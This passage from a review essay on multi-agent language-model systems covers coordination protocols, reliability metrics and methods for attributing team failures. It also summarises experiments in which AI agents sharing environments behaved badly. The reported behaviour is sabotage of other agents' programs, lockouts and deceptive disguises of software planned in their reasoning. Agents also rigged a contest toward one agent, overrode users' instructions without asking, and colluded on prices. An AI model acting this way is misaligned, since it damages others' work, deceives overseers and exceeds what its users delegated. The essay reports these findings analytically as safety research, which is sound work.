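The pilot used eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The final comparison used sixteen agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on somewhat easier tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality, and the score is the total divided by 16. In the final comparison, the gap between Sequential and Coordinator is about 1.7 points out of 16. Dochkina found gaps of similar size with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

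The best-performing protocol was partly designed, although the paper's subtitle is that self-organising agents outperform designed structures. The protocol fixed the speaking order and let each agent see all the earlier work. The agents chose only their roles and whether to sit out. Dochkina acknowledges this in the text and calls the protocol a hybrid. The protocol that gave agents the most freedom came last, well behind the protocol with a coordinator.

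The losing Coordinator protocol is also only partly designed, because a language model, not a person, assigned its roles during the run. Language models also chose the roles under Sequential. The protocols differ in whether one agent or all of them choose the roles, which is the difference between centralised and decentralised control.

Sequential and Coordinator also differ in what the agents know. Under Sequential, the tenth agent reads nine finished contributions before it starts, while Coordinator's workers act in parallel and see none of one another's work. Dochkina considers this information the main reason for Sequential's success. The explanation is plausible, because agents that all choose at once tend to pick the same roles, while an agent that reads finished work can fill a gap. But because the protocols differ in this way, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of choosing one's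 own role. That would take another team with assigned roles and the same fixed order. Sequential also takes longer, since sixteen agents have to work one after another.

Further evidence suggests that unstructured teams waste their members' knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let agents interact freely and compared each team with its best member. The teams fell short of that member by up to 41.1% on machine-learning tasks, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents could identify the expert but didn't use its knowledge well.

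### The weaker model and the missing agents

In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher when agents chose their own roles (0.594) than when roles were fixed (0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 compared with 0.574). Dochkina infers that self-organisation needs a model above some threshold of ability, and that a rigid structure works better below it.

Two models are weak evidence for a threshold. GLM-5 and the small GPT-4.1-mini both did better under Sequential than under Coordinator, so the reversal concerns free versus fixed roles and doesn't show that weaker models need a central coordinator. In the pilot, full autonomy scored poorly with a small model, but Dochkina gives no score for it with a strong one, so it is unclear from these results how much the protocol contributed to the failure.

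Some of the agents' behaviour was emergent. Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names across the experiments. Under Sequential, agents also abstained from contributing when they judged that they had nothing to add. This saves money, but in safety-critical work a necessary check may go undone if every agent leaves it to another. Dochkina reports that weaker models abstained too often and left tasks incomplete. Yet GLM-5, the example of a weaker model, abstained in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

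Dochkina tested resilience in teams of 32 agents by removing random agents, removing the best-connected agent, and switching a quarter of the team to another model. Quality recovered within one round after each change. These teams used arrangements other than the Sequential protocol, with every agent connected to every other, so the result does not carry over directly to that protocol.

The shocks were also mild, because removing an agent is like switching off an e-puck completely. The equivalent of the more harmful motor fault would be an agent that stays in the team and contributes confident, well-written mistakes. Under Sequential, every later agent would read those mistakes, and some might correct them while others might build on them. Removing agents doesn't test which happens more often.

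### When a language model marks the work

Dochkina used no human graders, and acknowledges that model judges may prefer longer answers, that the judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between series, and that all the tasks were synthetic. If the judge and agents share preferences, the scores could systematically favour one protocol, and running more tasks would not remove that bias.

Agachan and colleagues measured agreement among five such judge models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for usefulness. Part of the disagreement came from one unusually severe judge, but all five preferred the same kind of team on usefulness. Two human raters also differed in their preferences. One preferred the report from the team without a powerful manager in 14 of 20 pairs, and the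 other did in 7 of 19.

The results from Kim and colleagues deserve more weight because a program can check the answers to most of the benchmarks they used, for example by testing whether software works. However, these results too describe average performance.

### From average quality to the worst case

A good average score isn't enough to qualify a team for safety-critical work, though a poor one can rule it out. Sifakis's figure for safety-critical systems was one failure in a hundred million hours. Dochkina's main comparison had 120 tasks per model, and even if a model had completed all 120 without failure, that would only rule out a failure rate above about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Quality scores can also rise while ethics get worse, as they did in Shen and colleagues' consulting experiments.

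The hardest of Dochkina's tasks involved conflicting interests and incomplete information, both common in emergencies. There, the Claude team's score under the winning protocol fell from 0.875 to 0.594.

Several 2026 papers measure reliability more directly, mainly for single agents that use tools. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates three things that an average combines: whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task, copes with a reworded request, and recovers when a service it relies on fails. Researchers measure the first as the probability of succeeding in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of long tasks, 22.5% of model-task pairs succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

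The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent draws from a stable process. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this assumption doubtful for agents. Each step sets the conditions for the next, so a small early difference can change the rest of a run. Interaction between agents adds correlations. A team's past success rate therefore predicts its next run less reliably than the same rate would for a simple machine.

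*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the connection between agents and their tools, using a mix modelled on 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects. Over 1,350 runs with three agent frameworks and two sizes of model, the larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. How the surrounding software handled errors seemed to matter more, though the evidence is only suggestive. If this holds, an operator could gain more resilience by improving that software than by using a stronger model.

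*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) plants faults in the messages between team members, because many such faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in live use. The cause of a planted fault is also known from the start, whereas an unplanned error is much harder to trace back to one agent. The same method could show what error amplification means in practice. A tester would put one wrong figure into one worker's output and count how often it reaches the final report under each team structure.

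## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When a team of language models fails, its log may be more than a hundred steps long, and a single early mistake can reappear in many later steps. Researchers have built programs that analyse these logs to identify the agent and the step at fault. The programs have improved considerably since 2025, but on the standard test even the best pick the wrong step about half the time. The task is difficult partly because reasonable definitions of a cause can identify different agents as the cause of the same failure.

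### How Who&When labels a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The teams were working on questions for AI assistants, and many of the questions require web searches. In 126 of the runs, the team was assembled by CaptainAgent, a program that builds a team for a given task. These runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built teams such as Magentic-One and average 51.6 steps.

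Experts read the logs in several rounds until they agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula:

i* = min{ i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

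Here τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run that would have resulted if the agent had acted correctly at step i and the later steps had followed from that. Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, so i* is the first step at which a correction would have made the run succeed.

This definition excludes mistakes that a later agent corrected. It also excludes the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer, if correcting an earlier step would have prevented the failure. But the experts judged what would have happened from the log, without rerunning the teams.

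### Accuracy on the benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly split the log and chose the half it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), and reading step by step was best for naming the step (14.2%). Both figures are averages over the two groups of logs, with and without the model being given the correct answer to the task. Random guesses, averaged over the two groups, would score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the step result was barely better than chance.

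Two methods from 2026 do much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DUOTRACE, a filter that uses a neural network trained on successful runs to pick out the 20% of steps in a failed run that look most unusual. Another attribution program then reads only those steps and their immediate context. The best results came from using a program called CORRECT for this. EMFA, from Liao and colleagues, starts from the visible failure and works backwards through the steps whose output later steps used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This yields at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have saved the run.

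| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| CORRECT with DUOTRACE | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Across all 184 runs, CORRECT with DUOTRACE identified the right agent in 72.3% and the right step in 50.0%. EMFA's corresponding figures work out to about 69% and 45%.

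Small differences between methods mean little on a collection of this size. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best method on long logs is a difference of two logs out of 58. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three other language models, EMFA's step accuracy on short logs fell from 50% to about 40%. An older method, FAMAS, found the right step in 41.4% of the long logs, more than either newer method, but it requires repeated runs of the task and the correct answer.

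*BLADE* (2026) reports a higher figure for steps, 57.6%, averaged over five sets of failures. Simply giving a model the whole log scored 52.0% on the same sets, so these failures seem easier to diagnose than those in Who&When.

A larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures. It avoids the need for expert judgement by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* also uses inserted errors, as well as replays of failed runs, to train a small model for attribution. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

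### One overload, several culprits

Even someone who reads the logs perfectly might not be able to settle which agent was at fault. In an invented example, three agents manage a power line that can safely carry 600 megawatts. The researcher agent reports the limit as 900 megawatts. The checker agent should compare this figure with the operator's table but passes it on without doing so. The controller agent sets the flow to 90% of the limit it receives, or 810 megawatts, and the line overloads.

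The controller did its job properly. If either the researcher or the checker had done the same, the controller would have received the figure of 600 and sent a safe 540 megawatts. The earliest-error rule selects the researcher, because its mistake came first. A counterfactual test, which checks whether the failure would still have happened if a given agent had acted correctly, implicates the researcher and the checker equally.

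The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the blame by average contribution:

share of agent i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over every group S, of size |S|, that does not include agent i. v(S) is 1 if the failure happens when only the agents in S make their mistakes, and 0 otherwise. The formula amounts to adding the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often each agent's mistake triggers the failure. The overload needs both mistakes, so whichever is added second triggers it, and the researcher and the checker each get half the blame.

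Suppose the controller also makes a mistake. It counts a parallel line that is closed for repair, which doubles the flow on the open line to 1,620 megawatts. Correcting only the researcher's or only the checker's mistake would reduce the flow to 1,080, and correcting only the controller's would reduce it to 810. Both exceed the limit of 600, so no single correction prevents the overload. The controller's mistake is enough to cause the overload by itself, while each of the other two causes it only in combination with another mistake. If the mistakes are added one at a time, the controller's is the one that pushes the flow over the limit in four of the six possible orders.

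| Rule | Controller acts correctly | Controller also makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Researcher | None |
| Counterfactual test | Researcher and checker | Nobody |
| Shapley value | Researcher ½, checker ½ | Controller ⅔, researcher ⅙, checker ⅙ |

A definition that identifies no decisive error after an overload is of little use to an engineer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to cover such runs in *DCFA*. If no single correction would prevent the failure, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In the example, that is the controller's error. This works only if the failure can vary in severity, as an overload can.

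Wang and colleagues give their own case, a programming puzzle that three agents got wrong. A web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as the cause because correcting either earlier step would have helped but not been enough. They reached this conclusion without rerunning the agents. Their method uses a language model to predict how each corrected run would have gone, then measures how similar each result is to the right answer, which in this case was a single character.

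The Shapley value handles combined mistakes better than the other rules, but it needs many more tests. Three agents have 8 possible combinations of mistakes, and 20 agents have more than a million. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore estimates the shares, and it checks the method on artificial cases with known answers. The shares also depend on what counts as correct behaviour for each agent. For example, if nobody had asked the checker to check, one could argue that it made no mistake.

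For safety-critical teams, finding every faulty agent may be more useful than ranking them. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with faults planted in a clinical rehabilitation team and a financial trading team. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies exactly which agents were faulty.

### Testing a suspected cause

Investigators can test a suspected cause by going back to a step, changing it and letting the run continue. One replay per change was enough for TCAS, but a language model may act differently each time, so researchers have to replay each change repeatedly and compare success rates.

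Reruns also need a control, because a team that failed once might succeed the second time by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if the change it suggests makes the rerun succeed. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* compares those reruns with placebo reruns, in which the agent repeats its original action. The test accepts any change that works, even if it does not address the earliest cause.

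Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to check whether the steps that readers label as the first mistake are really where a run is lost. They measured an agent's chance of success after each step:

drop at step t = Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ

Vₜ is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the state after step t. On a failed run, V ends at zero, so the drops in V add up to the agent's initial chance of success.

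In one part of the study, the researchers examined 47 failed runs of a coding agent and restarted the agent 15,576 times in all. Four language models had marked a step in each run as the first mistake. At 107 of the 162 marked steps (66%), the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only seven labels matched the step with the largest drop. A person with a software background also labelled some of the runs. The researchers tested ten of that person's labels, and the chance of success did not fall at five of them. The language models' labels also differed from one another, and the two newest models marked a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs.

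The labels were also a poor guide to where to restart. In calculations from the measured success rates, restarting at the best point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, but restarting at the step a model had labelled did not improve it.

The study concerns single agents and does not test the labels in Who&When, but the experts who wrote those labels also worked from the text alone. A program that scores 50% on Who&When agrees with the experts half the time, and nobody has established how often the program or the experts identify a real cause.

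A step may still matter even if the chance of success does not drop after it, because V compares each step with what the agent usually does. If an agent makes the same mistake in almost every run, its chance of success is already low before that step and hardly falls afterwards, yet correcting the step could make the run succeed. Restarts of this kind show where a run went worse than usual for that agent. To find a habitual mistake, someone has to supply the right action and see whether the run then succeeds.

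### Which kinds of failure recur

An engineer can't learn which kinds of failure to expect by tracing just one. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted failures into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They used grounded theory, deriving the categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes their early work, in which expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure in five software frameworks on 150 tasks.

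*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares that Cemri and colleagues found in more than 200 logs from seven frameworks:

- Specification, 41.77%: for example, an agent disobeys the task's requirements or repeats steps it has already completed.
- Coordination between agents, 36.94%: an agent withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask when something is unclear.
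- Checking, 21.30%: the team stops too early, skips a check or approves a wrong result.

The dataset has since grown to more than 1,600 logs, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

The first two shares add up to 79%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute these failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the language models. The taxonomy can't support that contrast, because it records what went wrong in a log, and a better model might have avoided some of the same failures. For instance, repeating finished steps counts as a specification problem but could equally be a weakness of the model. The taxonomy also has no category for factual mistakes, such as the wrong limit in the power-line example.

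Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove every kind of failure, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organised group. They also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but found these were not enough either.

### What a record of delegation adds

Some failures happen because no agent took a necessary action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had to leave a database in the correct final state, and looked for the first change that made that state unreachable. Most of the failures contained no such change, because the agent had left out something it needed to do.

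An omission leaves no entry in a log. In the power-line example, the log would contain the researcher's message and the controller's action, and nothing in it would look wrong at the checker's step. An investigator can identify the missing check only if they know the checker was supposed to make it.

Designed coordination can supply that knowledge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that engineers should specify coordination separately from the agents and the information they can use. Such a specification lists the agents and the form of their inputs and outputs. It also determines who may write to whom, who has authority to decide, when agents wait for one another, how the team combines their results, when the work ends and what happens if something fails.

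This work aims to predict failures before a team of agents goes into use, but the evidence so far is thin. In the test, a single language model forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction-market questions under five forms of coordination. Three of the researchers' five predictions about the resulting errors held in the expected direction, but the differences between individual forms were not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

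The case for using such a specification in attribution is stronger, because it doesn't depend on those predictions. Investigators can compare the log with the specification, as they could with the flight plan for the drones in Orlando. If the specification requires the checker to approve every limit before the controller acts, a missing approval is a visible breach, and software could block the action until the checker approves the limit.

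Investigators need a record of the run as well as the specification, because a general description of roles will not show what an orchestrator asked each agent to do. A useful record would contain the wording of each assignment, the limits attached to it, the agent that accepted it and the agent with authority to approve the result. If a constraint disappeared when the orchestrator split up the task, investigators could then find the assignment that lacked it. *ReplayRCA* cites work in which fuller records and a reproducible environment improved attribution.

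Even a complete record has to be interpreted. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that agents exchange ordinary language, whose meaning can drift over several rounds without an obvious error in any one message. An agent can also fail in its duty without changing the outcome. In the second power-line case, the checker neglected its job, but the line would have overloaded anyway.

### Shared state and logs of changes

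Some teams have no delegation to record. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, Rodriguez (2026) describes language-model agents that arrange meetings by editing a shared schedule. They have no roles and don't message each other. The software scores each part of the schedule for problems such as double bookings, and any agent may propose a change to a part with a bad score. If proposals conflict, the software applies the one that improves the score most. The scores of finished parts slowly worsen so that the agents keep looking for improvements.

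This is emergent coordination within designed rules. On this task, it solved 48.5% of problems across 1,350 trials, compared with 11.1% for agents that discussed the schedule and 1.5% for a hierarchy. Rodriguez acknowledges that it is less transparent, because the agents neither explain their changes nor track what the others intend. If the final schedule contains a mistake, no agent was responsible for that part of it.

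One remedy is to log each change, with the agent that made it, the time, and the content before and after. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a cryptographically protected ledger in which nobody can alter past entries unnoticed. The ledger also links events that seem to have influenced one another, and the system divides responsibility among the agents using an approximate Shapley value.

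The links in Alqithami's ledger are its weak point. Establishing causes would require intervening in the running system, which is rarely possible, so the ledger relies on Granger tests. A Granger test checks whether one agent's past actions help predict another agent's next action better than the second agent's own past does alone. If two agents respond to the same weather forecast, one a minute after the other, the first may appear to influence the second although neither affects the other.

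In simulations where 10% of the agents were hostile, the system's first choice of suspect was correct 97% of the time. Finding a hostile agent that the researchers planted is probably easier than deciding which of several changes made in good faith spoiled a schedule.

Investigators can therefore use a protected log of changes to establish who changed what, and in which order, but they need further tests to establish causation. The last agent to edit a faulty entry may have been reacting sensibly to an earlier bad change. These tests are possible if the log stores enough to reconstruct the state before each change, including the agents' inputs and tool results. An investigator can then leave out one or more changes and let the agents continue.

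Such reconstruction often fails even under good conditions. Shen, Tang and colleagues worked with coding agents in isolated software environments and could rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others produced different output each time. Investigators of a power grid failure can't overload a real line again to test a theory, so they would have to use a simulator, and their conclusion would be only as reliable as the simulator's model of the grid.

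## Language-model agents that share an environment without agreed rules

Rodriguez's scheduling agents had no roles, but software decided which change to apply when their proposals conflicted. Agents may also share a server, a market or a code repository without such a rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes how groups of Claude models behaved in several such situations. Sonnet, Opus and Mythos are separate lines of Claude models. A higher number means a newer version, and Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5.

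### Three agents and one server

In the conflict experiment, three copies of the same model each had a virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic gave each episode four hours and ran 120 episodes per model. It based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

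The set-up makes a conflict likely, even though no one instructed the agents to fight. An agent installs its version and later finds a different one running. It has a job to finish and doesn't know that anyone else has a legitimate claim to the machine, so it restores its own version and tries to protect it. To the second agent, this looks like an attack on its work, and its response confirms the first agent's suspicion. All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

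The agents then turned to sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own software as another agent's.

No behaviour could have satisfied all three instructions, unlike in the case of the two rooms and one doorway, where a short detour let both agents reach their targets. The best available outcome was to stop and ask a human. A useful specification for the group would therefore be that no agent damages another's work. An agent alone on the server can't break this rule, so testing single agents would miss the problem.

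The disguises also make failures harder to attribute, because an investigator who relied on the server's records might blame the wrong agent. Anthropic could read the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted, where some of them planned the deception. The conflict arose from the three incompatible assignments and the lack of any rule about who could change the shared program. But the assignments don't fully explain the sabotage, because some models handled the same conflict much better than others.

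### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest remained unsettled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked a human to step in.

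The 98% includes episodes with sabotage. In some of the Mythos episodes that count as truces, one agent locked the others out and only later restored their access. On a live service, the lockout could do serious damage before it was lifted.

Agents can also reach a truce without involving the people who instructed them. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions. The agents settled the matter peacefully, but they made a choice that their users had not delegated to them.

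Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't automatically produce good coordination, and notes that the Mythos models often locked others out before making peace. Its results also show a large improvement from the oldest models to Mythos 5. These models differ in training as well as ability, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. An operator would need to repeat the test with every new version.

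### Identical agents and correlated failure

In an early trial of another experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in a shared store of code, and 18 chose the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of project. They ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

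Agents differ only in their underlying model, the information they have received and the software around them. If all three are the same, the agents tend to make the same decisions. This need not increase the average number of mistakes, but it makes mistakes more likely to happen together:

variance of the number of bad decisions = nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of agents, q is the probability that an agent makes a bad decision, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, which is 0 if the agents decide independently and 1 if they always decide alike.

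Suppose 30 agents each have a 10% chance of making a bad decision. The average is three bad decisions whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is 1.6 if the agents decide independently and 9 if they always decide alike. If a shared service fails when more than ten agents make bad decisions at once, independent agents will bring it down about once in 11,000 occasions, and agents that always decide alike will bring it down once in ten.

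The job-queue experiment shows how a decision that helps one agent can harm the system when every agent makes it. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

In a hypothetical example, ten agents compete for places in a queue that accepts one request a second, chosen at random. If each agent sends one request a second, each wins 10% of the places. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it sends 30 of the 39 requests and wins 77% of the places. Once all ten have switched, each wins 10% again, but the queue has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

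An operator could foresee this and limit how many requests each agent may send. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules themselves, but says the forum's success would depend on their instructions, their motives and the model's tendency to collaborate. The company also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. This expectation is less reassuring where one operator runs many copies with the same instructions, as Waymo does with its cars.

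### Matching prices without a private channel

Similar behaviour can help agents coordinate at someone else's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. In the textbook single-round version, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

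When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason to avoid a price war. Suppose three sellers buy at 10, sell at 16 and share 30 customers equally, so each earns 60 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 takes all 30 customers and earns 179.70, a gain of 119.70. If the others respond by cutting prices until they reach 10, that seller earns nothing in each later round, 60 less than before. After two such rounds, it is worse off than if it had kept its price at 16.

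Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in a competitive market also end up charging about the same. Prices that stay well above cost are stronger evidence, but Anthropic does not say how high prices settled without the private channel. The experiment does show that closing a channel may not stop agents from coordinating if they can see the effects of one another's actions. Closing the channel also removes the clearest evidence of coordination, because investigators can no longer read the agreement and have only a series of public prices that each seller could defend.

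The agents did not cooperate in every game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players earn more if they all cooperate than if they all defect, but each is tempted to defect. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Groups also made poor decisions when their members had no conflicting goals. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while each decisive fact was known to only one agent.

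A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, when choosing at random would have been right half the time. This is a failure of composition, because the models could solve the problem but the groups did not bring the facts together. Human groups make the same mistake, either because nobody mentions the unshared facts or because nobody insists on them once a consensus has formed.

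Giving more weight to a lone dissenter, an obvious remedy, could make agents easier to deceive. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. The sources' reports overlapped, so an agent could in principle identify the liar from the contradictions. On a route-choosing task, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical would improve results on one of the two tasks and worsen them on the other.

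### What 45 agents gained from a forum

The most useful coordination occurred in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview, using tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates, as a measure of computation.

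| | Independent agents | Agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| The same, core code only | 3.2 | about 5 |

The group with the forum found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as much computation, so it found about three times as many per unit of computation. It could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core code. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core. Excluding those flaws, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws per token. The group's rate still looks somewhat higher, and excluding the tokens it spent outside the core would raise it further, but the figures are too rough to rank the methods with confidence.

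The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the forum, because the two groups differed in how freely they could choose where to search. A better comparison would give 45 independent agents the same freedom and budget. The methods complement each other, since only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results.

Anthropic calls the group a swarm, though it designed part of the coordination by setting up the forum, the reviews and the final decision. The agents chose where to search, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The task suited them because a flaw one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work.

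### Assigned roles and a chief executive

Building a game is harder to divide among agents because each agent's code has to work with the others'. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game for the web. It told some groups only to form teams, gave some a list of team roles, and gave some a "CEO" agent that assigned the work.

These differences mattered little, unlike in Kim and colleagues' controlled comparisons of team structure. None of the games ran at a playable speed, and all had incomprehensible interfaces. When every result is this poor, a comparison can hardly show whether one structure is better.

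The choice of model had a clearer effect on how the agents worked together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these changes became part of the game. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

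### Conventions that no one announced

Anthropic presents many of these outcomes as unexpected, but they may still be predictable. Simpler experiments by other researchers suggest that some group behaviour follows measurable rules.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but wasn't told it belonged to a larger group.

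Groups of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, each with as many pairings as there were agents. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. A mathematical model of such naming games that predates language models reproduced the process well.

The groups chose some letters more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn, which is not a statistically significant preference. It chose M 48.7% of the time after one interaction and 56.3% after two.

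The preference for M came from how the model responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, returned to M in 84.8% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45.1%. Differences like this pushed whole groups towards M.

A tester can discover this group bias by giving a single agent many possible histories, because the percentages above describe how one agent responds to a given history. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation, which is true if one tests only an agent's first choice.

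### How the size of the group changes the outcome

A follow-up study used this approach to predict groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, limited the choice to two words, which leaves 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. They recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then simulated large groups from the resulting table. The simulations agreed closely with groups of real language-model agents. For very large groups, one equation replaces the simulation:

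dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k to something else, and the sum counts those whose memory changes to k.

Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, groups of 3 settled on the favoured word in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large groups never agreed, which the equation also explained.

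Interaction could also reverse a preference. For one pair of words, Llama agents preferred one word when asked alone, but groups of six or more settled on the other. A test with five agents would have missed the reversal. In an article for City St George's, University of London, Quadir reports that the researchers advise testing groups across a range of sizes.

As in the conformity experiments, "misalignment" here doesn't imply a conflict with human values. All the agents in each group ran on the same model, so the thresholds may not hold for groups that mix models.

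### Agreement among a thousand agents

Larger groups are not always more predictable. In a 2026 *Science Advances* article, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents that could see everyone else's current choice between two meaningless options. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing. Most models followed the earlier equation for conforming agents, without the term for a model's own leaning.

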